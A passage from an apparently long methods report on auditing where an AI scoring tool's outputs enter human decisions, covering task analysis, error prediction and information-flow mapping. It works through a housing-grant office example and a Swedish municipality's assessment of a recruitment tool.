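SHERPA works less well when the person has the right information and gives it too much weight. If a caseworker correctly reads a score of 34 and refuses a household that qualifies, the analyst enters "wrong selection", the same entry she would make if the caseworker had misunderstood the eligibility rules.

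SHERPA also examines one operation at a time. *State of science*, a 2021 review of research on human error, concludes that the field must move beyond individual errors to failures of whole systems. If the housing office's money ran out partway down a list sorted by score, SHERPA might find no errors, because each caseworker could have carried out every operation correctly.

### Adding AI agents to the analysis

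In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, Dominic Furniss extends HTA and SHERPA to work that people share with AI agents. He is a consultant at Human Reliability Associates, which offers the method to clients, and he drafted the article with help from Claude, an AI model. He wants analysts to find out how people currently do the work, including their workarounds, before adding any AI system to the diagram. He bases this on an intensive-care study in which nurses sometimes departed from hospital rules when a patient urgently needed a drug.

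The analyst then maps people and AI systems together. In Furniss's example, the original task has three steps: an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With an AI system there are seven. The system monitors the reading and alerts the operator, who reviews its recommendation and confirms or overrides it. The system then adjusts the valve, the operator monitors the result, and the supervisor reviews the system's log before approving the change. The operator used to read the instrument herself but now reacts to an alert, so if the system fails to raise one, she may not know there was a decision to make.

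Furniss adds three groups of failures to SHERPA's list. Some belong to the AI system, such as invented facts, miscalculations and bias from training data. Others arise between the person and the system, such as accepting a wrong recommendation, losing concentration while monitoring, losing skills through lack of practice, and being unable to take over when the system fails. The last group comes from how the work is designed, for example when designers leave people with monitoring work that nobody could do well. With these additions, the refusal based on a correctly read score of 34 has its own entry, over-reliance.

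He also lists conditions that make failures more likely, including how rarely a person needs to intervene and whether the system explains its outputs and its confidence in them. An auditor can check several of these without running an experiment. For example, caseworkers who have had reason to correct only one score in 200 have had very little practice in noticing a bad one.

The extension gives the auditor better questions, but Furniss reports no test of whether analysts who use it predict more failures than analysts who don't. Some of the new entries are also hard to apply to a single operation. For example, a caseworker loses her skill over months, so the analyst can't assign that loss to a single row of the table.

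### What people notice and what they could do

HTA captures what people do and in what order better than it captures how they think. *Cognitive task analysis*, a 2006 review, concludes that traditional task analysis is sufficient for describing physical steps but often inadequate for the mental processes involved. "Judge how urgent the case is" is one row in the housing table, although most of the decision may happen at that step.

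Analysts use cognitive task analysis to find out what happens inside such a row, usually through interviews. The interviewer typically asks an experienced worker to recall one difficult case and goes through it with her several times, asking what she noticed first, what she took it to mean, what else she considered and what would have changed her mind. The result is a list of cues and judgements, which in the housing office would include the score, the eviction date and the tone of the landlord's letter. The caseworker might also describe a rule that no manual would contain, such as ignoring scores in the middle range but looking for a reason to refuse when one is below 30.

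Interviews can't reveal cues that people don't know they are using. Annett describes skilled operators who were unsure how they reached an important decision. By blocking one source of information at a time, analysts found that an operator was unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. A caseworker may likewise be sincere but mistaken when she says she pays no attention to the AI system's score. The auditor should treat her answer as a hypothesis and test it by hiding the score and checking whether her decisions change.

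Rasmussen and his colleagues at Risø developed cognitive work analysis from the 1980s for work in which no single sequence of steps is correct. The analyst maps the constraints people work within but does not specify how they act within them. The five phases cover the work domain, the control tasks, the strategies available, the division of work between people, and the skills they need. The first two are the most useful for finding where an AI system's score enters a decision.

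Work domain analysis describes the setting independently of any task or worker. Its main tool is a hierarchy with five levels:

- purposes: keep households from losing their homes;
- values and priorities: fairness, speed and staying within the budget;
- functions: establish need and allocate money;
- capabilities of the available resources: the tool estimates need from recorded income and arrears, and a phone call can reveal what the records leave out;
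- physical resources: the software, the files and the telephone.

Links between the levels connect each resource with the purposes it serves. The scoring tool, one of several means of establishing need, is at the bottom, with its capability just above it. If caseworkers still have the files and enough time to phone people, they can establish need without the score. If the office moves the files to an archive or cuts the time per case to five minutes, the score may become the only practical means, even though the manual hasn't changed. An auditor could see this in the hierarchy before anyone made a decision under the new conditions.

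The decision ladder, which belongs to the second phase, is a diagram of the stages a decision can pass through. One side rises from an alert, through observing information and identifying the situation, to weighing options against goals. The other descends through choosing and planning a task to carrying it out. Experienced people often skip stages, and the analyst draws these shortcuts across the ladder. On the full route, the score is one piece of information that the caseworker observes before she works out what situation the household is in. A rule to refuse below 60 creates a shortcut from observing the score straight to refusing. The ladder shows the difference between these two uses of the score, but not how often caseworkers take the shortcut.

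Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues (2010) found in *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis* that the two methods produce highly complementary outputs, and they see a benefit in applying both to the same system. For the housing office, hierarchical task analysis would show where the score comes in the sequence of tasks, and cognitive work analysis would show whether caseworkers had a workable alternative to it.

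### Would two analysts produce the same analysis?

There is little direct evidence that different analysts would divide the housing office's work in the same way. Stanton and Young published the best-known figures in *What price ergonomics?* (*Nature*, 1999). They trained eight people in each of several methods and compared the resulting predictions with how 30 people used a radio-cassette machine.

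| Method | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| HTA | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| SHERPA | 0.392 | 0.238 |
| Keystroke-level model, which adds up the time taken by each small action | 0.916 | 0.769 |

These are correlations, where 1 is perfect. The figures for HTA are poor, but they come from newly trained people and one device, and HTA isn't designed to make predictions on its own. Stanton and Young don't specify whether reliability means agreement between analysts or the consistency of one analyst over time.

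Later tests of SHERPA are more informative, although the researchers gave the participants a finished HTA and so tested only what came after it. Harris and colleagues asked eight engineering graduates to predict pilots' errors twice, four weeks apart. The correlation between a participant's first and second predictions was about 0.7. They measured accuracy with an index that combines hits (*H*), misses (*M*), false alarms (*F*) and correct rejections (*C*):

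*S* = ½ × [*H* / (*H* + *M*) + 1 − *F* / (*F* + *C*)].

Random guessing would score about 0.5. The participants averaged 0.68 the first time and 0.71 the second in the paper's table, though its text gives the figure as about 0.6. They also differed widely. At the first attempt, one participant predicted 38 of 104 errors and another predicted 83, using the same hierarchical task analysis (HTA).

Pooling the predictions helped a great deal. Together, the eight participants predicted 52 of the 57 errors that pilots reported, with only four false alarms. But each participant alone had produced at least 27 false alarms, so the pooled false alarms must have been counted by a different rule, which makes the improvement hard to judge. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Dallat, Salmon and Goode) also reports high validity for a related method when participants'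 analyses were pooled. If resources allow, an auditor should have several people analyse the work separately and compare the results.

A structured method seems better than none. Stanton and Baber's *Error by design* compared 36 students who used SHERPA with 36 who had only had general teaching about human error. Both groups predicted the mistakes people would make at a vending machine, and the researchers observed 75 purchases. The SHERPA group correctly predicted more of the errors but also raised more false alarms. Stanton and Baber warn that too many false alarms could ruin a method's credibility. If an auditor reports 60 ways the score might mislead caseworkers, the office may not read any of them.

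HTA also takes time and skill. In a study that Annett cites, nine engineering students tried 11 methods on a car radio, and HTA took the longest. In another, most students who had just learned HTA struggled to build an adequate hierarchy for painting a door or making a cup of tea. Better training improved the results but didn't remove all the problems. Practitioners also skip steps, and only half of the studies in a survey of professional work specified a stopping rule.

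HTA's defenders judge it by whether its recommendations work. Checking this is the seventh step, but Annett admits that analysts rarely if ever report the results. Stanton and Young surveyed 18 professional ergonomists for *Is Utility in the Mind of the Beholder?*, and none could point to documented evidence that their methods were reliable or valid. More than 15 years after first calling for such evidence, Stanton found that books on ergonomics methods had changed very little. *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, classes HTA as mainly descriptive, which is less than Annett claims for it. A good description is still useful to an auditor deciding where to look for a score's influence.

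### Task analyses written by language models

HTA is slow, so an auditor may want a language model to do it. *Human Tool* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to divide a task hierarchically and label each step as "AI execution" or "User participation". The prompt is meant for planning work that a person and a model will do together. An audit would need more than these two labels, because it examines the steps that involve both the person and the AI system, and "User participation" would cover even a caseworker who merely confirms a score.

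Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested Claude Opus 4.1 on a related and more demanding task. They had the model invent two accident scenarios at a nuclear power plant, both involving a ruptured steam generator tube. The model then wrote a human reliability analysis, which assesses how operators might fail, using a method developed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two experts in that method reviewed the result.

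The scenarios were technically coherent, and the model correctly identified critical operator actions. But it omitted steps that the method requires, including the account of how events unfold, the timeline and the task analysis. It mixed in terms from other methods and treated cooling and depressurising the reactor as separate events, which analysts commonly model together because each affects the other. It also listed the dominant failure types before anyone had calculated a probability. Hildebrandt and Arigi concluded that such an analysis was unsuitable for safety-critical use, but that models could help with scenarios and first drafts.

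This was one analysis by one 2025 model, so it is weak evidence about what newer models can do. The model also had no procedures or data from an actual plant, and that would limit even a more capable model. If a model analysed the housing office from its manual alone, it could produce a tidy table in which caseworkers read the file before the score, and the auditor would not learn that the list of new cases has a score column.

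## Information-flow maps of a decision process

A task analysis lists operations and who carries them out, but not what information passes from one operation to the next. The housing table marks the supervisor's review as joint work only because the analyst happened to know that the caseworker sees the score before writing her note. An information-flow map shows this dependence.

Brännström and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden developed the Information Flow Model (IFM), a detailed method for drawing such maps. The method is inspired by the logician Jon Barwise's work on information flow. It describes people and software in the same terms, so an analyst can put a scoring tool and a supervisor in one diagram.

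### Sites, channels and networks

The model's sites hold information, such as an application, a score or a decision, and its channels turn that into new information. Calculating a score is a channel, and so is a caseworker's choice between a grant and a refusal. Square brackets mark a static site, which is reference material that a channel consults. The model's authors give this example:

Application, [Eligibility criteria] → *Eligibility check* → Eligibility result.

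Sites and channels together form a network, which the formal definition writes as

*N* = ⟨*S*, *C*, *T*(*S*), *T*(*C*), 𝒯, ℛ⟩.

*S* is the set of sites and *C* the set of channels. *T*(*S*) and *T*(*C*) give each site and channel a type, such as "ranked list" or "filter". 𝒯 is the system of types, including which types are special cases of others, and ℛ is a set of rules for inferring further properties from the types.

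In a valid network, each site is the output of at most one channel, and no channel's output may feed back into an earlier channel, so the network has no cycles. The sites that no channel produces are the network's inputs, In(*N*), and the sites that no channel uses are its outputs, Out(*N*). All the others are intermediate results. In later work, Brännström and colleagues reduce the definition to ⟨*S*, *C*, ≥⟩, where ≥ is an order that places every channel's inputs above its outputs. This order determines which sites are upstream and downstream of a given site.

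Real work has cycles. If a caseworker revises her note after a phone call, the analyst has to draw two sites, "first note" and "revised note", with the call between them. This is manageable for one revision, but much less so for a long exchange with a chat assistant.

A whole network can also serve as one channel in a larger network, and an analyst can open any channel to show the network inside it. The questions an auditor can answer from the map depend on how much of this detail it shows. A coarse map shows only that the household's file feeds the score, so an auditor can't rule out that a doctor's letter in the file affects the score. If the analyst divides the file into its parts and finds that the tool reads only income and rent arrears, the auditor can rule this out, because no path runs from the letter to the score.

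### From sketch to analysis

The method has six steps:

1. Sketching. The analyst draws the main stages, inputs and outputs informally, working with staff, from interviews or from documents.
2. Refinement. She turns the sketches into a network that obeys the formal rules.
3. Types and roles. She describes each site and channel and records who is responsible for it.
4. Bias and decisions. She examines each channel for ways in which its results could systematically depart from its described function, which is what the model means by bias.
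5. Stakeholders and risk. She connects the decisions to the people they affect and the harm these people could suffer.
6. Analysis. She uses the network to assess matters such as oversight and traceability.

The analyst traces a bias downstream until a channel corrects it or nobody uses the affected information further. The analyst traces a possible harm upstream, from the person affected towards the causes of the harm. If the two traces meet, the bias may have contributed to the harm.

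*Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) uses a five-step version. Two interviewers made separate sketches during each interview and combined them afterwards. They then refined the network one channel at a time, partly to limit the influence of their assumptions about the whole process. If a channel doesn't fit the rules, the analyst may need another interview, or there may be a real inconsistency in how the organisation works.

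### The housing office with the score first

In the housing office's current practice, the map has four channels:

| Channel | Carried out by | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Clerk | Form and attachments | File |
| Score | Tool | File, [scoring rules] | Score |
| Decide | Caseworker | File, score, [eligibility rules] | Grant or refusal, note |
| Review | Supervisor | Refusal, note, [eligibility rules] | Ruling |

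Grants and refusals are separate sites, and each application ends up at one of them. Because the caseworker sees the score before she writes the note, the score is an input to the channel that produces the note. The path from the score to the supervisor's ruling is

π(Score, Ruling) = {Score, Refusal, Note, Ruling}.

A supervisor who reads only a caseworker's note is not an independent check on the score. If she upholds 95% of refusals, the caseworkers may be making good decisions, or their notes may leave out the facts that would have led her to disagree.

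The path to a grant, π(Score, Grant) = {Score, Grant}, doesn't include the supervisor at all.

### The housing office with the note first

Now suppose that the office removes the score column from the list of new cases. It shows a caseworker the score only after she has saved a note that she can no longer edit. Her work then divides into two channels:

File, [eligibility rules] → *Assess* → Note

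File, note, score, [eligibility rules] → *Decide* → Grant or refusal

The path from the score to the ruling shrinks to

π(Score, Ruling) = {Score, Refusal, Ruling}.

The map no longer has a route through the note. This is true even if the tool calculates the score before the caseworker opens the file, because the map depends on what reaches her before she writes.

The score can still influence the supervisor through the refusal. It can affect whether the caseworker refuses, and therefore which cases the supervisor sees. She also knows before reading the note that a colleague has turned the household down. To remove this route as well, the office could give her a random sample of notes, without the decisions or the scores, and ask what she would decide. No path would then run from the score to her answer. She would still depend on the caseworker, and would probably never learn of a doctor's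 letter that the caseworker had overlooked.

Reordering the work also changes the decision. Brännström and colleagues point out that the order of decisions determines what evidence is available for each one, so inserting or replacing a step can mean that the final decision is made on completely different grounds. In the new order, the caseworker writes down her own view before she sees the score.

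### Questions a map can settle

Brännström and colleagues list four things an assessor needs to know about an AI component to avoid the framing trap: where it sits, how its outputs affect later outcomes, how it obtains its inputs, and where those inputs originate. They also use the map to find out who makes a decision. For the current housing process, an auditor could answer as follows:

| Question | Where to look | Answer in the housing office |
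|---|---|---|
| Where is the AI component? | Its channel | Between the file and the caseworker's decision |
| What feeds it? | Upstream of the channel | The file that the clerk prepares, and the scoring rules |
| Where do the inputs originate? | The edge of the map and beyond | Households that managed to complete the form |
| Which outcomes can its output reach? | Downstream of the score | Grants, refusals and rulings |
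| Does a person stand on the path? | Who carries out each channel | A caseworker for every outcome, a supervisor for refusals only |

The map can't fully show where the inputs originate, because its input sites get their contents from outside the process. For example, if families without internet access rarely apply, nothing inside the network will show this. The auditor can still use the map to find where to ask.

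If software automatically refuses everyone who scores below 20, information flows from the file to the score to the refusal letter, and the only person upstream of the letter is the clerk who filed the form. Almost every process involves a person somewhere, so an auditor needs to look for one who could have decided the case differently. In the recruitment case, the same tool could fit into the municipality's process in several ways, and in the most automated one, only AI channels determined which applicants fell below the cut-off.

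The list sorted by score is harder to classify. When the money runs out, the applicants at the bottom get nothing because of what caseworkers decided about other applicants. A complete map would show those decisions upstream of the outcome, connected to it through a site for the remaining money. The auditor has to check whether anyone on that path read *this* applicant's file.

Two identical values can also be produced in different ways. Suppose the tool can't read some files, and the vendor's staff score those by hand. A 34 from the tool and a 34 from a person look the same on the caseworker's screen, although the person may have read the household's letters and the tool didn't. Brännström and colleagues argue that the meaning of a result depends on the whole path that produced it, so a caseworker who doesn't know how a score was produced may misjudge how to use it.

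### Answerability

An auditor may be able to see the whole map, but the people in the process usually see only parts of it. Brännström and colleagues call a question answerable for a role if the information available to that role is enough to settle it. They define a role as

*R* = ⟨*Q*, *S*, *V*⟩,

where *Q* is the set of questions the role legitimately needs answered because of its rights or duties. *S* here is the part of the structure that the role knows, for example from training or documentation, and *V* is the part of the running process whose actual contents the role can read, for example in logs or on a screen.

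A question is settled for someone in a given role when the answer is the same for every process consistent with what that person knows. Suppose the supervisor wants to know whether the score could have influenced the notes she reads. If she knows only that caseworkers use a score and write notes, both versions of the housing map remain possible, and she can't answer. Once she learns that caseworkers cannot see the score until they have saved their notes, only the second version remains possible, so she knows the score could not have influenced them.

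She could settle that question from the structure alone. To find out what a particular household scored, or whether the caseworker opened its doctor's letter, she needs the record of that case. Brännström and colleagues compare the structure to a manual and the record to live gauges. A reader needs the manual to interpret the gauges, but can't get today's readings from it. The housing office's procedures might permit a caseworker to reopen a note after seeing the score, but only the record could show whether she did so on 3 March. The record would mean little to someone who didn't know that higher scores indicate stronger cases.

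The question "What would have changed my result?" is harder to answer because it concerns a case that never happened. An auditor with access to the tool can enter different rent arrears and see the new score. She can't rerun the caseworker's decision in the same way, because the caseworker remembers the case. She could therefore tell the applicant how the score would have changed, but not whether the caseworker would have decided differently.

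A mostly complete view of a process can mislead if it omits one route to the outcome. If caseworkers discuss difficult cases over lunch, they may settle a case there and write the note afterwards. The supervisor, who sees only the file, the score, the note and the refusal, therefore can't safely conclude that the note explains the refusal. The formal rule is conservative and treats the visible note as at most a side effect, rather than a step towards the outcome, whenever an undescribed route could have produced that outcome.

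On this account, a system is transparent to a role only if someone in that role can answer all their legitimate questions, so the same office can be transparent to an auditor and opaque to an applicant. Brännström and colleagues suggest that an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act may count as meaningful if it gives the person the answers they need. They offer this as a structural condition, not an interpretation of the law. Their framework doesn't determine which questions are legitimate, and they report that many organisations struggle to state their own obligations clearly enough to derive the questions from them.

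Answerability also leaves out whether a person can understand the answer or act on it. A supervisor might be able to answer every question about a refusal but lack the authority to reverse it.

### Activity diagrams

An activity diagram shows the order of actions, with a separate lane for each person or system. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses these diagrams to find risks early in a system's design. Each arrow between a human lane and a machine lane marks an interaction. The analyst asks how each interaction could fail, adapts general failure types to the case, and traces causes upstream and effects downstream.

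On the human side of the interaction, she asks whether people use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. On the machine side, she asks about accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. Stability matters particularly if the housing office grants everything scoring 60 or more, because a difference of a few euros in arrears could then move a household from 59 to 61 and reverse the outcome.

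Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic system that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule. The controller may be unable to understand a recommendation in time. After several such failures, she may start to ignore the system, or she may follow it without understanding it. The same failure at the same crossing could therefore eliminate the system's influence or make it nearly total, and an auditor can't tell from the diagram which will happen.

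Activity diagrams make timing and repeated exchanges easier to see than the Information Flow Model does. However, a list of human–machine crossings would omit the arrow from the caseworker to the supervisor, since both are people, and the score's indirect route follows that arrow. The auditor would find this route only by tracing the effects downstream, and Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed method for doing that.

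### Decision provenance and reviewability

Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and their colleagues approach the problem through record-keeping. Decision provenance tracks where the data behind a decision came from, what systems did with it and what followed from the result. Reviewability extends the records to the organisation around the system. Brännström and colleagues describe reviewability as based on documentation and separate roles, and object that it treats the technical system largely as an opaque component.

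The two approaches fit together well because an analyst can mark which sites on a flow map leave a record, then ask which questions someone could answer from those sites alone. Suppose the housing office stores every score, note and decision, but not when the score appeared on the caseworker's screen. Its records would be consistent with both versions of the map, so nobody could later use them to tell whether the score came before a particular note.

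### Graph measures of influential steps

Once a process is a graph, an analyst can calculate which of its points are the most central. Das, Le and colleagues (2025), in *LawFlow*, did this for legal work. Law students played lawyers who advised clients on setting up small businesses, while software recorded their actions and reasons. To find the decisions that shape later work most, the researchers combined the time students spent on each step, the students' own views and a measure called betweenness centrality. The standard formula for a point *v* is

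*B*(*v*) = Σ σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) / σ(*s*, *t*),

where σ(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest routes from *s* to *t*, σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*, and the sum covers all pairs of other points that a route connects.

Note-taking ranked among the top three steps in seven of the ten scenarios analysed, and questioning the client in four. Students also spent much of their time on this early stage. An auditor could reasonably look there first, since an AI system that drafts the notes of a first interview may affect everything the lawyer does afterwards.

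Centrality is still a poor measure of influence. In the housing map with the score first and the reference documents left out, the file has a betweenness of 5, because every route from the form to the five later sites passes through it. The score has a betweenness of 0, because the file also feeds the caseworker's decision by a shorter, direct route. The score's betweenness would be 0 even if caseworkers followed it in all 1,000 cases.

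*LawFlow* also shows roughly how much a map without cycles simplifies. The students' workflows contained 13.4 cycles on average according to the paper's table, or 17.5 according to its text, with large differences between scenarios. When a language model chose the steps from the same plan, the average was 0.4. If an auditor has such a model draft a map, the map may therefore omit many of the returns to earlier steps.

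### Possible influence and incomplete maps

A path on the map shows only that influence is possible. The housing office's map would be the same whether the score changed 150 of the office's 1,000 decisions or none. Brännström and colleagues say that nobody can detect bias from structure alone either. The analyst can only identify where bias could arise.

A missing path is more informative than an existing one, provided the map is complete. If no route leads from the score to the note, the score can't have shaped the note, and the auditor doesn't need an experiment to test it. But the map shows only what the modeller learned from people or documents. It could miss, for example, a caseworker who asks a colleague for the score before writing her note, which restores the path the office meant to remove.

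An auditor can reduce this risk by interviewing people in different roles. In one recruitment firm, recruiters didn't know that a matching tool discarded their job description whenever the client had supplied one. She can also draw a suspected route alongside the official one. If she thinks some caseworkers use a chat assistant to summarise long files, she adds a second channel from the file to the note and looks for evidence of which channel they use.

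There is little independent evidence on how well the method works. Staff who saw the finished recruitment map found it accurate and clearer than their existing documents, but some had supplied its information. The researchers didn't interview any candidates for that study. One of the method's developers co-owns the firm that carried out the municipal assessment, a conflict of interest that Brännström and colleagues disclose. They also don't report how closely two analysts' maps of the same process would agree, so an auditor who relies on the absence of a path on the map should have a second person map the process separately.

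## Field studies of organisations that use or plan to use AI

Researchers can find out what a map or a task analysis has left out by watching people do the work or asking them how they handle real cases. These field studies sometimes reveal practices that nobody would have written down.

### A municipality and a recruitment tool

A Swedish municipality considering an AI recruitment tool commissioned an assessment before installing it. The municipality fills posts ranging from senior management to large numbers of temporary jobs. Brännström and colleagues describe how the assessors collected evidence. They read the provider's documents and watched a live demonstration to learn about the tool. They also interviewed two of the provider's representatives and two municipal employees who had encountered the tool when applying for jobs elsewhere. They studied the existing hiring process by reading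 the internal guidelines and holding ten interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, personnel staff and technical staff.

The tool interviews applicants by chat. It first removes those who fail a mandatory requirement, then asks the rest a series of questions. A separate module scores each answer, adds up the weighted scores and ranks the applicants. The provider and the municipality jointly write the template that sets the questions, the scoring models and the weights, so the municipality would share responsibility for which answers score highly.

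For senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager grade applicants on a four-point scale and bring the grades to the shortlist meeting. Brännström and colleagues report that the scale is deliberately rough, because the grades aren't the main thing the recruiter and manager contribute. They also bring the impressions of the applicants they formed while grading. A scoring tool might supply more precise grades, but it would remove those impressions, and the municipality's forms would not show the loss.

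### Three ways to install the same tool

Brännström and colleagues modelled three ways of fitting the tool into senior recruitment. They call them minimal integration, assessment integration and full integration.

| Version | What the tool takes over | Basis for the shortlist | Who can exclude an applicant before the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Receiving applications and checking mandatory requirements | Human grades and a meeting | Software for a failed requirement, otherwise people |
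| Assessment | The same, plus the grading | A meeting that works from the AI ranking and scores | Software for a failed requirement, otherwise people who have the ranking in front of them |
| Full | The same, plus the choice of shortlist | A cut-off in the AI ranking | Software |

Suppose 200 people apply for a post and 40 of them lack a required qualification. In the minimal version, the recruiter and the hiring manager assess the other 160 as they do now. In the assessment version, the people at the meeting receive a ranked list of the 160 applicants and may discuss any of them, although nobody at the meeting has graded any applicant. In the full version, with a cut-off after the first 20, the software excludes another 140.

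Brännström and colleagues write that no human assessor sees the applicants below the cut-off, but the provider does send some interviews to its own human scorers. Even then, nobody at the municipality would see those applicants, and the scorers don't decide where the cut-off falls.

A hiring manager makes the final selection in all three versions, so the municipality could truthfully declare that "a manager decides who is hired" whichever it chose. In the full version, however, she would choose among 20 people whom the software had picked. The tool is identical in all three, so testing the tool alone could not distinguish them.

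The assessment version is the hardest to judge in advance. Brännström and colleagues expect the ranking to become the starting point of the meeting, because accepting it takes no effort and departing from it means opening each applicant's detailed scores. That is plausible, but no such meeting had taken place. A hiring manager with strong views might equally ignore the list and ask for the CVs.

The companion paper models high-volume recruitment. There, the middle version instead places the tool's score beside a recruiter's own assessment of a video interview, with no rule for reconciling the two.

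In the high-volume process, recruiters form their first impressions of applicants from a self-recorded video, which gives weight to appearance and fluency. Fully integrating the tool would remove the video and so reduce the risk of judging applicants on these traits. But recruiters also use what they have learned about applicants to match them to suitable vacancies. The tool doesn't do this matching, so recruiters would have to do it knowing less about each person.

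### What recruiters could see and change

Recruiters receive the tool's results as a ranked list in the software they already use to manage applications. They can open any applicant's record and read each question, answer and score. They can't edit the scores, so a recruiter who thinks a score is wrong can't correct the ranking.

Brännström and colleagues regard this as a likely cause of automation bias. A recruiter who accepts the ranking has nothing more to do, while one who disagrees must work out her own order outside the tool. The amount of reading makes disagreeing even more work. If 160 applicants each answer 20 questions, a recruiter who spends 30 seconds on each answer needs almost 27 hours to read them all.

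The provider stated that the tool supports recruiters and doesn't make decisions. Brännström and colleagues observe that this description promotes human oversight and also passes responsibility to the recruiter. An auditor can make the statement more concrete by asking a recruiter to disagree with one score during the demonstration and watching what she has to do next.

The assessors also found that some of the scores didn't come from AI, because the provider sends a minority of interviews to outsourced human raters. Its documentation explains when this happens, but the recruiters' screen didn't show which applicants the raters had scored. Applicants didn't know either, since the provider told them that AI would evaluate them.

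The software and the human assessors base their scores on different information. The software scores each answer separately, after a translation step that removes some traces of the applicant's grammar and spelling. Human assessors read the whole interview, so an awkward early answer can affect how they judge a later one, and they see more clues to the applicant's background. The provider had tested its most widely used scoring models and detected no bias by gender or ethnicity, but those tests did not measure bias in the human assessors.

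The undisclosed scoring could also mislead an audit of influence. If a recruiter rejects someone because of a low score, the auditor will probably record that an AI output influenced the decision, even though the score may have come from a person in another company.

It wasn't clear to the two employees who had been applicants that the chat system and the scoring system were separate. Technical documents would be unlikely to reveal this confusion. The chat system only records answers, but an applicant who believes it also scores them may try to win it over. Two people are too few to show how common the misunderstanding is.

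### Questions that became harder or easier to answer

Brännström and colleagues rated which questions each role could answer before the tool arrived and in each version. Some of the ratings are as follows:

| Who asks | Question | Before the tool | Minimal | Assessment | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Does this applicant meet the criteria? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No for those below the cut-off, partly for the others |
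| Recruiter | Can I verify that we treated applicants consistently and without discrimination? | Yes | Yes | Yes for the design of the process, partly for actual cases | No for those below the cut-off |
| Personnel manager | Which steps use personal data, and can I trace it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Person hearing an appeal | Do the records show that staff followed the procedure? | No | No | Partly | Partly |

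The recruiter loses the most under full integration. Before the tool was introduced, she could say whether an applicant met the criteria because she had read the application herself. Under full integration, she has no judgement of her own about applicants below the cut-off. The hiring manager has a similar problem when she asks whether she can take responsibility for the decision, given how it was reached. The researchers rate that question as answerable before the tool, but unanswerable under full integration for applicants below the cut-off.

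Records improve in some respects. The old shortlist meetings left little more than rough grades and personal notes, whereas the tool keeps the questions, answers and scores. Someone hearing an appeal could therefore reconstruct more of the process, even though the people making the decision would know less at the time. But Brännström and colleagues attribute the earlier gap entirely to informal note-taking, which the municipality could have fixed without buying anything.

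The only obstacle to answering the personnel manager's question is equally simple. Applicants' answers go to human scorers whose involvement the screen doesn't show.

Even the better records leave gaps. The researchers imagine an applicant who appeals after a rejection. Her third and fourth answers were hostile and understandably scored zero, but the next 16 also scored poorly even though they were competent. The person hearing the appeal can see that something is wrong but can't find the cause, because the records don't show whether software or a person gave those scores, or how. The applicant remembers the conversation in detail but knows almost nothing about what happened to her answers.

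The researchers derived these ratings from their model of the process. They didn't test recruiters on the questions, so a recruiter might do better or worse than the table suggests.

### Changes after three months

The assessors interviewed key people at the municipality again three months later. By then the municipality had introduced formal checkpoints and new routines for documenting hiring decisions, including informal ones, and required the provider to disclose which applicants the provider's human assessors had scored. Managers had used the report in their planning, and the municipality had used it for staff training and begun further work on automation bias. Participants found the modelling demanding and its language sometimes unfamiliar, but they valued the discussions because these brought out habits that nobody had put into words before.

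These changes are useful, particularly since two of them directly address faults the assessment identified. They don't show that the municipality now hires better people or treats applicants more fairly. The evidence for them comes mostly from interviews with the organisation that commissioned the report, which has some reason to say the report was worth having.

The case is also limited to one municipality and one tool, and the assessors finished before any recruiter there had used the tool on a real vacancy. Confidentiality prevented the researchers from quoting interviews or internal documents, so readers can't check how the researchers derived the model from this material. The auditing firm Brännström co-owns received payment for the assessment but not for the academic research.

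The main gap is that every effect on recruiters' behaviour is still a prediction. To test the prediction about the shortlist meeting, an auditor would have to sit in on several meetings after installation and note whether anyone opens the record of the person ranked 90th.

### Drugs given before the prescription

Research in an English intensive-care unit shows how far ordinary work can differ from what such a model would assume. In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) studied how staff give drugs through a drip. The unit used no AI for this, but its staff wanted to know how automated and autonomous technology might help. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes work as a set of functions that affect one another and examines how each varies on ordinary days.

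The researchers held roughly monthly meetings and workshops between September 2018 and May 2019, walked through the process twice and had clinicians demonstrate the infusion pumps and computer systems. Nobody followed nurses through whole shifts. Because the clinicians belonged to the research team, much of the evidence is their description of their own work. Being on the team probably made them more candid than they would have been with outsiders.

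In principle, a doctor writes a prescription and a nurse then gives the drug. In an emergency, the doctor may give the order aloud and write it down later. If an infusion is about to run out and no doctor is available, a nurse may also continue it, expecting an order to follow. She records what she has given, and then has the extra task of making sure the doctor writes the prescription.

Dominic Furniss describes the practice more bluntly in Human Reliability's later article. Nurses sometimes broke hospital rules by giving urgent drugs without a prescription when no doctor was free. They considered this less risky if the nurse was experienced, the drug was mild or the patient was already receiving it. The team thought of a system that would let a nurse record an unprescribed drug and alert a doctor at once. The nurses answered that nobody could build this, because managers who learned of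 the practice would ban it more firmly. The nurses were also uncomfortable telling management about it at all.

This is one consultant's recollection, several years after the work, but it suggests that people may have good reasons for leaving a manual uncorrected. An auditor who interviews nurses in front of a manager will probably hear the official version. She would do better to speak to staff separately and agree beforehand what she will report and in how much detail.

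The order of events matters when auditors look for an AI system's influence. If the hospital installed software to check prescriptions for dangerous doses, the warning would come too late whenever staff injected the drug before the prescription was written. A map based on the hospital's rules would show the warning before the injection in every case.

The same thing could happen in the housing office. Suppose a family faces eviction on Tuesday afternoon. A caseworker phones the landlord that day and promises the grant, then completes the case on Wednesday morning. The office's log shows that she saw the score at 9.02 and approved the application at 9.05. An auditor with only the log would conclude that the score could have influenced her decision, although she had made it the day before.

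### Second checks that vary

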